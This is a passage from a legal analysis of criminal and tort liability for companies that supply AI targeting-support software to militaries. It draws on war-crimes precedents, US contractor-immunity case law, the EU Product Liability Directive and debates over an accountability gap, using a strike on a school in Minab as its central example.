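The Rome Statute's main provision on assistance, Article 25(3)(c), covers a person who aids a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. In 2016, trial judges at the International Criminal Court held in a case about bribed witnesses that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence, not merely know that the help will assist it. This test is difficult to apply to a business, because a supplier usually wants to be paid and may not care how the customer uses the product. Judges can infer purpose from conduct, but they would need evidence that a supplier's executive meant to make the crime easier.

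Article 25(3)(d) covers any other intentional contribution to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. The Court used this provision in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy stress that he did not carry out the killings himself but provided weapons and other support. The judges required a significant contribution to the crimes. They acquitted Katanga of rape and sexual slavery because the prosecutor had not proved that those crimes were part of the group's common purpose. An executive's responsibility would similarly depend on which crimes the commanders intended, and general knowledge that an army was brutal would not be enough.

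The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone applied a customary test that is easier to meet than the purpose requirement. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must know that the help assists the crime but need not share the perpetrator's aim. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 1998 that helpers need not know exactly which crime will follow, as long as they know that one of several crimes will probably occur and one of them does. The International Criminal Court applies its own statute instead, and national courts apply their own criminal law, which may resemble either standard.

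Command responsibility seldom fits a supplier. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. For civilian superiors, a prosecutor must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. An executive can discipline the company's engineers but cannot give orders to a targeting officer or court-martial a pilot. Switching off a service may hinder an attack, but the power to do so is not command over the people who carry it out. Article 28 would fit better if a contractor's own employees operated part of the targeting process and committed war crimes while their manager ignored the crimes.

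### What the poison suppliers knew

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing vermin, to the SS and other customers. The law report of *The Zyklon B Case* identifies them as the owner, Bruno Tesch, his second-in-command, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's first gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution alleged that they had supplied the gas knowing it would kill prisoners in concentration camps.

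Tesch denied this. In a statement now in The National Archives in London, he said that nobody had told him the gas was for use on people and that none of his travel reports mentioned it. His former bookkeeper, who by Tesch's own account had no reason to wish him ill, testified to having read one that did. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials* records that both were executed in May 1946 and that the court acquitted Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had told its members that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty if he could not influence or prevent the deliveries. The case has limited weight as precedent because the court gave no reasoned judgment, but it suggests that an executive who renews a contract faces more risk than an engineer who learns of the crimes but has no say in the sale.

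Frans van Anraat, a Dutch chemicals dealer, sold Iraq at least 1,160 tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, according to Disarmament Insight (2009). The chemical has civilian uses in inks and dyes, but Iraq made mustard gas from it. A Dutch court sentenced van Anraat to 15 years in 2005 for complicity in war crimes, and an appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007. *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* reports the appeal court's finding that he knew Iraq could and would use the resulting weapons against its enemies. He was acquitted of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population, according to International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

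The Dutch Supreme Court upheld Van Anraat's conviction in 2009 but took six months off the sentence because of delay. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that he had remained Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after the 1988 gas attack on Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people, and that the court treated this as evidence that he had taken part intentionally. This finding is especially relevant to software services. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the trial judge had already rejected the excuse that the attacks would have happened without him. By the same reasoning, a software company could not defend itself by arguing that a competitor would have taken the contract.

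### Prosecuting companies and their directors

Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits the International Criminal Court to natural persons, so it could try a supplier's executives but not the company. The United States has not joined the statute, which makes a case at the court over Minab unlikely even against executives. Some national courts can try companies, and two European cases show how far such prosecutions have progressed.

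On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the company paid nearly €5.6 million to three armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a plant in Syria running in 2013 and 2014. The defence claimed extortion, but the court said Lafarge could have stopped operations once it knew about the groups' demands. The court fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for financing terrorism. Lafarge and four former executives must jointly pay a further €4.57 million for breaching sanctions. The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, to five.

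The convictions are not final because Lafarge and eight co-defendants have appealed (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria*, 2026). Global Cement (2026) reported that Lafont and Herrault would leave prison on 27 May under judicial supervision. The judgment concerned payments to terrorist groups, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the money assisted a particular war crime.

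A separate French investigation into Lafarge's alleged complicity in crimes against humanity remains open and is closer to the question of supplier liability. In 2021 France's highest court ruled in that investigation that an accomplice need not share the perpetrators' purpose, provided the accomplice knows of the crimes and helps bring them about. However, the court was considering payments to an organisation whose purpose it regarded as exclusively criminal. A state's armed forces also carry out lawful operations, so knowing that the customer is an army is much weaker evidence that a supplier knew of crimes.

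The Swedish prosecution of two former Lundin Oil executives involves a state's army. Ian Lundin, the former chairman, and Alex Schneiter, the former chief executive, are accused of complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. According to Daily Maverick (2023), prosecutors allege that the company asked the government to secure a possible oilfield, knowing that this would mean seizing the area by force. The army and allied militia then attacked civilians. Both men deny the charges. Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter.

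The trial began in September 2023 and ended in May 2026. The court has postponed its ruling from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges need more time to write the judgment (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Johansson (2026), in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, quotes a defence lawyer who considers anything but a full acquittal unthinkable. A conviction would support the view that executives can be accomplices to a government's forces. But the executives are accused of asking for military action, whereas a software supplier normally provides a tool for action that the state has chosen.

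### Scharf and Bazzy's proposal

Scharf and Bazzy argue that courts can adapt existing rules to AI-assisted strikes without a new treaty. They would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate" and apply a commander's duties to the people who control it. The duty to train troops would become a duty to design and test the software properly, and the duty to intervene would require people to monitor it and stop it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the humans at fault. Scharf and Bazzy count developers and procurement officers as commanders because whoever sets a system's thresholds and chooses its training data influences whom it flags. These people could then be guilty if they should have known about violations.

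The proposal also treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator". Anyone who knowingly contributes to a system with a substantial risk of unlawful harm could be an accessory to the resulting crimes. Scharf and Bazzy rely on Katanga's conviction and on *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. They argue this would discourage companies from staying ignorant of how their systems work.

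Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. Other scholars have tried to support it with an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that holds members of a group guilty of one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires fault, that the International Criminal Court has never applied it, and that the tribunal for Cambodia found no basis for it in customary law as it stood in 1975.

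The proposal would bring the law closer to where people influence targeting, but it is hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute. Article 25(3)(d) requires a group of persons with a common purpose, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent. If the officer made an honest mistake, calling the software a co-perpetrator does not make the strike a war crime. Katanga's conviction rested on his knowledge of what the group intended, which is a stricter requirement than accepting a risk. The Court's appeals judges also held in Thomas Lubanga's case in 2014 that a defendant must foresee a consequence as virtually certain, which leaves little room for *dolus eventualis*.

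At one point Scharf and Bazzy propose extending accessory liability to people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. That is a negligence standard, and negligence is not enough to make someone an accomplice under Article 25 or the customary test. Article 22 requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, and defence lawyers would argue that the rules on who counts as an accomplice should be read just as strictly. The proposal is more persuasive as an argument for changing the law than as a description of current law.

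### One strike in three variants

Suppose a company supplies an army with a decision-support system. The system marks a working clinic as an ammunition store, an officer approves the target, and a missile kills thirty people. The table compares three variants of this case. In the first, an update has introduced a defect that nobody has noticed. In the second, a company executive knows about the defect and hides it to protect the contract, while the officer honestly believes the building is an ammunition store. In the third, credible reports have shown that the army's commanders knowingly attack clinics. The executive reads the reports and renews the service anyway, and the officer then approves this strike knowing that the building is a clinic.

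| Test | Unknown defect | Known defect, hidden from the army | Continued service after reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, Article 25(3)(c) | No liability | No liability as an accomplice | Begins if the executive means to facilitate the attacks |
| Group crime, Article 25(3)(d) | No liability | No liability as an accomplice | Begins when the executive knows that the commanders intend such attacks and still makes a significant contribution |
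| Customary knowledge test | No liability | No liability as an accomplice | Begins when the executive knows that the service is assisting probable crimes and it has a substantial effect |
| Command responsibility, Article 28 | No liability | No liability | No liability unless the executive has effective control over the people who commit the crime |
| Scharf and Bazzy's proposal | Possible if the company should have known | Likely | Likely |

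The unknown defect is the easiest case under existing law because the officer did not intend to attack a clinic and the executive did not know about the defect. Poor testing does not make anyone an accomplice to a war crime, though it may support a claim for damages, which requires much less proof of fault.

In the hidden-defect case, the executive behaved far worse than the officer, but the officer's honest mistake means there is no war crime for the executive to assist. A prosecutor might instead use Article 25(3)(a), which covers committing a crime through another person even if that person is innocent. This could apply to an executive who deliberately gave the army a false label so that it would destroy the clinic. An executive who hid a fault to save a contract probably hoped it would never matter, so intent would be hard to prove. Ordinary national crimes such as fraud, or negligent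 homicide where it applies, would be easier to prove. People who believe the law leaves an accountability gap can fairly cite this case.

The case for prosecution is strongest when a supplier continues its service after learning of the attacks. Suppose the executive first learned of them in March, renewed the contract in April, and the missile hit the clinic in May. The renewal and any later updates could be criminal help, but work completed in February could not, unless the executive already knew enough by then. The content of the reports also matters, because a high number of civilian deaths may result from careless or even lawful strikes, whereas messages in which commanders discuss patients inside their targets are evidence of intent.

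An executive might avoid reading the reports to be able to deny knowing what they contain. Courts can infer knowledge from facts such as warnings from employees, but they still have to find that the executive knew. The prosecution must also connect the service to the crime. If the officer had already chosen the clinic and used the software only to file the paperwork, the software's effect may have been too small for liability. Its effect would be much easier to prove if commanders relied on it to find clinics and match weapons to them.

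### Tools with many lawful uses

Suppliers object that a map, a language model or a cloud server has many lawful uses. An army may use the same product to plan evacuations, repair vehicles and carry out lawful attacks. If general awareness of possible misuse were enough for guilt, companies might refuse to supply any army at war, including one lawfully defending its country. The purpose requirement in Article 25(3)(c) protects ordinary trade from this risk.

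A product's lawful uses do not protect a supplier who knows that a particular customer is using it for crimes. Zyklon B was a pesticide, and thiodiglycol had ordinary industrial uses. Once van Anraat knew that Iraq would use his thiodiglycol to make mustard gas for war, he did not need to know about individual targets, because every use of mustard gas in war was unlawful. A company whose software supports hundreds of strikes a day needs more specific knowledge, since many of those strikes may be lawful.

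Appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal disagreed about whether a supplier's help must be specifically directed at the crimes. In 2013 they acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, who had sent weapons and personnel to the Bosnian Serb army. They reasoned that the recipients were fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and that his help was not specifically directed at the crimes. A year later, a different panel held that customary law contains no such requirement. The later view is the better reading of the tribunal's case law as a whole. Under that view, mixed use of the help is not a complete defence, but it makes knowledge and substantial effect harder to prove.

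A supplier's risk of criminal liability therefore depends on what it provides and what it can see. An integrator whose engineers adjust the ranking of targets during a campaign may learn what commanders are doing, and its work directly affects which buildings they attack. A cloud host, such as Microsoft in its work for Israel, may see little of what a customer stores. But if investigators or its own staff show the host that a particular service is supporting unlawful attacks, and it keeps that service running, the fact that other customers use the same servers for payroll does not excuse it.

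## The view that suppliers should pay damages

A victim's family has to prove less to win damages than prosecutors do to win a conviction. The family does not have to show that an officer committed a war crime. In some product cases it does not even have to show that the supplier was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. An executive who hides a fault to save a contract would be hard to convict as an accomplice, but the company could still face this kind of claim.

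In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from a defective product even when nobody can prove negligence. He reasoned that the manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and prevent others, and that it can insure against the rest and spread the cost over its customers. The same reasoning applies to targeting software. The supplier writes the code, receives the error reports and decides when to release a fix, while the family of someone killed in a strike can do none of this and the officer using the software can do very little.

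The argument from control gives no reason to make a supplier pay damages for a mistake it could not have caught. That would seem to exclude a wrong label in a government database. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), however, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, a publisher of aviation charts, after an aircraft hit a mountain in Alaska. The error was in the government's approach procedure, which Jeppesen had accurately charted, but the court still treated the chart as a defective product. The supplier of a platform that displays the Defense Intelligence Agency's labels is in a similar position, although it has less time to check thousands of entries than a publisher has to check one chart.

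US courts disagree about whether software is a product. If a judge treats it as a service, the family has to prove negligence. But most of the claims that come closest to an AI-assisted strike have failed because the customer was the US military.

### The government contractor defence

The government contractor defence shields suppliers from some lawsuits over products built to government specifications. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which the U.S. Supreme Court explains at length in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In *Boyle*, a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward.

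The court reasoned that nobody can sue the government for choosing one helicopter design over another. If a state jury could punish the manufacturer for the same choice, state law would interfere with a federal decision. Manufacturers would also raise their prices to cover the risk, so the government would end up paying.

The defence has three conditions, and a supplier must meet all of them:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
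2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Many purchases fall outside the defence. In an example from *Boyle*, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. A U.S. state may still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and the state's law. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 2026 that the defence also does not generally cover a stock model or a defect that the specifications did not address.

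The defence works best for purpose-built hardware. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a claim over an MV-22 Osprey that crashed after its engine took in sand during a landing attempt. The courts held that the defence barred the claim against the manufacturers.

### Specifications for software that keeps changing

A contract for targeting software may require it to combine certain data feeds or to detect vehicles with a given accuracy. Neither requirement determines whether the map shows how old a label is, so a claim about the missing date looks more like the air conditioner example than the hatch example. No official can approve a vision model's numerical weights the way an engineer approves a drawing, because nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do. Palantir also sells much of its underlying software to other customers,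 which makes parts of Maven look like a stock product.

Palantir would answer that the Pentagon has shaped Maven for years. Officials asked for features, tested releases and kept using the system after seeing its faults. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), holding that the Air Force had in effect approved a defective cable by reordering it after learning of the defect. If the Pentagon renews a licence knowing that labels go out of date, it may have approved that weakness too.

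Because the software is updated, the history of each feature matters. If officials tested and approved a version that displayed a date beside every label, and the supplier removed the date in the next version without anyone at the Pentagon noticing, the earlier approval would not help the supplier. The defence would be strong if an official had asked the supplier to remove the date because it cluttered the screen. A model that is less accurate than the supplier promised in the contract does not conform to its specifications, whoever approved them.

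Frequently updated software can therefore meet the *Boyle* conditions, but only for features that officials considered. A supplier that sends weekly changes without a record of government review will have trouble proving approval for most of them.

### Claims that arise from combat

When the harm happens in war, suppliers can also argue for protection similar to the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but the government remains immune from claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of its forces in time of war. This exception does not itself cover suppliers, because the statute's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors, but lower courts have extended similar protection to them.

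The closest precedent for Minab is the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992). On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States for negligence and sued companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system, including General Electric and RCA, for defective design. Their suit failed, as had an earlier one by relatives of four passengers, which named 12 contractors, according to the trial judge, Tashima, in *Nejad v. United States*.

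Judge Stephen Reinhardt rejected both sets of claims in his *Koohi* opinion. He held that "time of war" included undeclared hostilities and that the exception applied even when US forces hit a target by mistake. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make forces cautious in battle, and saw little sense in compensating victims of military negligence when so many other innocent people suffer in war. The forces therefore owed no duty of reasonable care to the people they fired on. The court reasoned that imposing this duty on the manufacturers would bring back what Congress had meant to exclude.

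This reasoning is weaker for manufacturers than for sailors. A captain may have only a few minutes to identify an aircraft, but an engineer who tests a display months earlier is not under fire. Caution at that stage does not hinder the crew in battle and may help them.

In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another federal appeals court went further. Iraqis detained at Abu Ghraib prison had sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators there. The court barred tort claims against any service contractor integrated into combatant activities under the military's command. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because the government had neither required nor authorised the abuse. A supplier whose engineers support a targeting team during a campaign could have used the *Saleh* rule even if those engineers had ignored the military's instructions.

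The US Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three on 22 April 2026, in a case brought by Winston Hencely, a US soldier. An Afghan employee of a subcontractor had set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in 2016, fracturing Hencely's skull and injuring his brain. The Army found that the contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise the man, who built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. The court held that Hencely could sue under state law because the government had not ordered or authorised the conduct he complained of. Even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only when the conduct can reasonably be considered the military's own.

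Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the change as a shift from a categorical rule to an inquiry into the specific conduct. To win, a software supplier must now connect the alleged defect to a military decision, not just show that the military used its product in combat. The court also noted that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from liability for their own actions.

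It is uncertain how much of *Koohi* survives *Hencely*. The families of the Iran Air 655 passengers complained about how companies had designed Aegis, which sounds like the companies' own conduct. But the passengers died because a US captain ordered an attack, whereas Hencely's injury did not come from any American use of force. A court could accept everything in *Hencely* and still hold that nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military targets. The better reading is that a hidden software defect is not a military decision, but a judge would have to go further than the Supreme Court did to adopt it.

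### Claims under international law

Foreign victims used to have another way to sue, under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. The statute lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law, and in 2004 the Supreme Court said it could support a few modern human rights claims. Three Iraqis tortured at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators, under the statute in 2008. In 2024 a jury awarded each of them $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026.

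Victims lost one way to seek damages from suppliers in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a case about surveillance technology. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had built systems that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them for their religious beliefs. On 23 June the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026) also reports an eight-to-one ruling that the Torture Victim Protection Act, a 1991 statute on torture and extrajudicial killing, does not cover people who aid and abet those acts. That statute would be of little use after a US strike anyway, since it concerns acts under the authority of a foreign state.

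In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit reversed the Abu Ghraib verdict on 28 August and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The *Cisco* ruling had preserved claims for only the three wrongs that eighteenth-century lawyers recognised: piracy, violations of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors. The Iraqi plaintiffs argued that their claims resembled piracy. Judge Quattlebaum answered in a concurrence that piracy means robbery on the high seas. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the men may in principle sue again, but not on the international-law claims that the jury accepted.

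*Cisco* did not abolish ordinary tort claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that the *Cisco* plaintiffs now argue that the trial court can still hear their claims under state law. Within nine weeks, the Supreme Court made it easier to bring state-law claims against military contractors and barred most claims under international law. A family suing a software supplier today would have to rely on state law, or on foreign law that a US court agrees to apply.

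### Limits on suing the US government

Suing the government instead is even harder. Besides its combatant-activities exception, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims about discretionary decisions, such as which software to buy. The Foreign Claims Act, which allows the military to pay for some damage abroad, excludes harm from combat.

In January 2026 the families of two Trinidadian men killed in a US strike on a boat sued the federal government in Boston. GBH's *Families of 2 men killed in boat strike sue Trump administration* (2026) describes the suit as probably the first wrongful-death case from the US campaign of boat strikes. Deaths at sea fall under separate maritime statutes, so a victory for those families would do little for victims on land.

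The government's immunity gives plaintiffs more reason to sue suppliers, and it can also make suppliers pay for other people's mistakes. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, explained that South Carolina law could make Fluor liable for all of the soldier's compensatory damages even if the military shared the blame. Under a similar state law, a software supplier that was a tenth at fault could owe all of the compensatory damages. Some states instead divide damages by fault, which is fairer to the supplier but may leave a victim's family with compensation for only a tenth of its loss.

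### Political questions and state secrets

Under the political-question doctrine, courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. In *Koohi* the Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine did not bar the suit, partly because the relatives sought only damages and did not ask a judge to direct military operations. The doctrine can still become an issue if a supplier defends itself by blaming the officers, because the court may then have to judge whether their decisions were reasonable. Alito called this the "empty chair" problem, because Fluor planned to blame a military that was not on trial.

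The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, which sometimes ends the whole case. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), the estate of a sailor sued the makers of the defensive systems on the USS Stark, a frigate that Iraqi missiles had hit in 1987. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the estate could not prove its claim without secret information about those systems. In a case about Maven, a claimant would want the test results, the software logs and a record of what the officers saw on the day, and this evidence would be at least as sensitive. The government does not claim the privilege lightly, but in *Hencely* it had not ruled out claiming it, even for evidence about a base that US forces had left years earlier.

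### Indemnities

A contract can move the cost of a judgment without changing who is legally liable. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, allows the Defense Department to promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. Federal budget law otherwise forbids agencies to make open-ended promises to pay. An indemnity makes families more likely to be paid, but it also weakens the supplier's reason to take care, unless it excludes losses from defects the supplier knew about or should have found.

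CACI sued the United States for the cost of any judgment, though no such promise was at issue before the jury. The Fourth Circuit dismissed that claim as moot after the Iraqis lost, so the case leaves open whether a contractor that loses such a suit can recover the cost from the government.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become more favourable to claimants. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service there after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. Anyone who suffers personal injury can claim, not just the buyer. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect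 caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that whichever it is asked to presume is likely.

The directive contains no general exclusion for military products. Under its wording, a company that sells defective targeting software to a European army in 2027 could owe damages to a civilian whom the software helped to misidentify. The army's negligence would not reduce the company's liability to the victim, and the company could not exclude that liability through a contract with the army. The law in the United States is sharply different.

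The directive would still be difficult to apply to military cases. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court would have to decide what safety a civilian near a lawful target is entitled to expect from a targeting system. Governments would also resist disclosing classified evidence. The directive does not help the families in Minab, because Palantir supplied Maven to the Pentagon outside the EU market and before the new rules applied.

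### Why US law protects suppliers

The oldest argument for immunity is that suppliers who had to pay for every wrongful death would charge the government more or refuse the work. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider risk and pricing after *Hencely*. The military may also have good reasons to accept an imperfect product. A commander defending a base against missiles may prefer software that is fast but sometimes wrong, and a jury that sees only the one fatal error may undervalue the attacks the software stopped.

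Alito also raised objections about the conduct of the war. A contractor that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to follow orders, commanders may have to testify instead of doing their jobs, and a US court might apply the law of the country where the fighting took place. The majority was less worried about foreign law, which American courts have long applied when a case requires it. It also observed that Congress protects contractors when it wants to, as it has for those that carry out atomic weapons tests.

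Those who want suppliers to pay reply that immunity removes the incentive to warn and test. *Boyle* partly addresses this by making immunity conditional on warning of known dangers. Without that condition, a supplier might keep quiet about a danger, since reporting it could lose the contract and hiding it would bring no liability. But a company that never measures how often its map shows outdated labels has nothing to report and may keep its immunity, while one that does measure must warn of the errors it finds and creates evidence that claimants can use.

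The government can also punish a careless supplier by refusing to renew its contract, or by suing it under the False Claims Act if it lied about its testing, but neither compensates the victims' families. The threat not to renew is also weak if the Pentagon believes that only one company can supply the software, as it said when it awarded Palantir a contract without competition.

The price argument does not justify full immunity either. If liability raises the price of unreliable software more than that of reliable software, the government can learn from prices which software is more reliable. The argument for protecting suppliers is strongest when officials knowingly accepted a risk, and weak when the supplier concealed a defect or never looked for one.

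### A claim by a Minab family

Suppose the mother of a pupil killed in Minab sues Palantir in a US federal court. She alleges that Maven presented the school as a military building without clearly warning how old the label was, and that it failed to connect the target with newer information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not share data.

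She cannot realistically add the United States as a defendant, because her claim arose in a foreign country and from combat. Nor can she use the Alien Tort Statute after *Cisco*. She could bring an ordinary wrongful-death claim in federal court, because federal judges can hear disputes between foreign citizens and American companies. The judge would then decide whose law applies. Many states start with the law of the place of injury, which here is Iranian law, unless the judge finds that another state has a closer connection or that Iranian law offends local public policy.

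Palantir would next ask the judge to dismiss the case as a political question. The plaintiff's best answer is to limit her claim to whether the display met a reasonable engineering standard, not whether the United States should have attacked the base next door. Keeping the claim that narrow becomes harder once Palantir blames the officers.

The contractor defence would depend on records that she does not have. If the Pentagon approved the way Maven displayed old labels, knew the risk and received what it had ordered, she loses. If the specifications did not cover label age, or Palantir knew of a fault and did not report it, the defence fails. Palantir would then cite *Koohi*, and she would cite *Hencely*. Which of the two cases controls is probably the most important legal dispute in the case. Under current law, a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit would have good reason to follow *Koohi* until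 a higher court overruled it.

If she got past that, the government could still claim state secrets over the logs and test results. Published findings from the military's investigation might let her prove part of the case without that evidence. But Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) found that, nearly four months after the strike, US authorities had not explained why it happened or who was responsible.

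Causation would be the hardest fact for a claimant to prove. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence, even though the target-development platform contained alerts. If those alerts appeared in Palantir's software, the company could say that its product had worked and the customer had overridden it. The claimant could answer that a safe design would make such alerts harder to bypass, and that a supplier should expect busy officers to try. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says investigators found that excessive use of Maven had contributed to the strike. Overuse suggests fault by the Pentagon more than a defect in the software, unless Palantir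 had encouraged officers to trust the system more than its testing justified.

Based on these reports, her claim would probably fail. It would be much stronger if an internal document showed that Palantir knew its alerts did not reach the officers who approved targets and had not told the Pentagon. If she won, any indemnity in the contract would determine whether Palantir or the US taxpayer paid her.

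## The view that current law leaves a gap

The mother in that example would probably receive no compensation from Palantir or the United States, and if the officers made an honest mistake, no court could convict anyone of a war crime. Some scholars conclude that the law itself is at fault, because its rules depend on finding one person or body that had the authority to attack, knew what was wrong and could have prevented it.

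In an AI-assisted strike, different actors often hold the authority, the knowledge and the technical control. The commander who orders the attack may not know how often the software is wrong. A model developer may know which buildings its model tends to confuse, but does not know which building the army will attack. The company that owns the platform can change how the map displays an uncertain label, but it cannot cancel a strike. Suppose a missile hits a clinic because an uncertain label looked certain on the screen. The commander relied on the system, the developer had disclosed an average error rate, and the platform company had built the display its customer asked for, so each can truthfully point to the part the other two played. Bechrakis writes that responsibility "remains formally human" while privately designed systems shape the decision before a person makes it.

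### Guilt, compensation and explanation

Writers often use "accountability gap" to refer to different problems. A gap in criminal guilt means civilians died in an attack that would have been a war crime if someone had intended it, but nobody had the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A gap in compensation means nobody has to pay the victims. A gap in explanation means nobody can establish, or will disclose, how the attack went wrong.

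The compensation gap is wider than the Minab case suggests. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for what they lose in war, and that nobody is liable for harm that was lawful and unintended. If a lawful strike on the naval base had killed a child in the street outside, her parents would have had an even weaker claim than the families of the pupils.

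Decision-support systems make the explanation gap harder to close. With an autonomous weapon, investigators can at least ask who decided to release it. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that responsibility may be harder to apportion when a human and a machine made the decision jointly. An officer may have relied on the software's ranking, a colleague's advice and a half-remembered briefing, and may not be able to tell afterwards which was decisive.

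A state can compensate victims' families without anyone being held criminally responsible, which closes one gap but leaves another. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, but it did not admit liability and nobody had stood trial.

### Heller's reply

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, responds to the argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because nobody could be punished for their errors. He accepts that such weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways that no human foresaw, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible, but he argues that this already happens with human soldiers. A bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries the bombs into a village. A drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral,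 genuinely believing that they are Taliban fighters, also commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent.

Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He argues that a gap counts against the machines only if they would cause more unpunished errors than soldiers do, and that critics have to show this.

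Heller also doubts that spreading a decision among many people protects the guilty, since a prosecutor needs only one person with the necessary knowledge. He imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who had tested the weapon did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

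This example is weaker than it looks. A person can be an accomplice only if there is a crime to assist, and on Heller's account the officer committed none. A prosecutor would have to charge the programmer as the principal offender and prove that the programmer intended the deaths or, in a court that accepts recklessness, consciously took the risk. The prosecutor would face the same difficulty with the executive who hides a defect from the army. In both cases one person had the authority and another had the knowledge, which is what critics of current law complain about.

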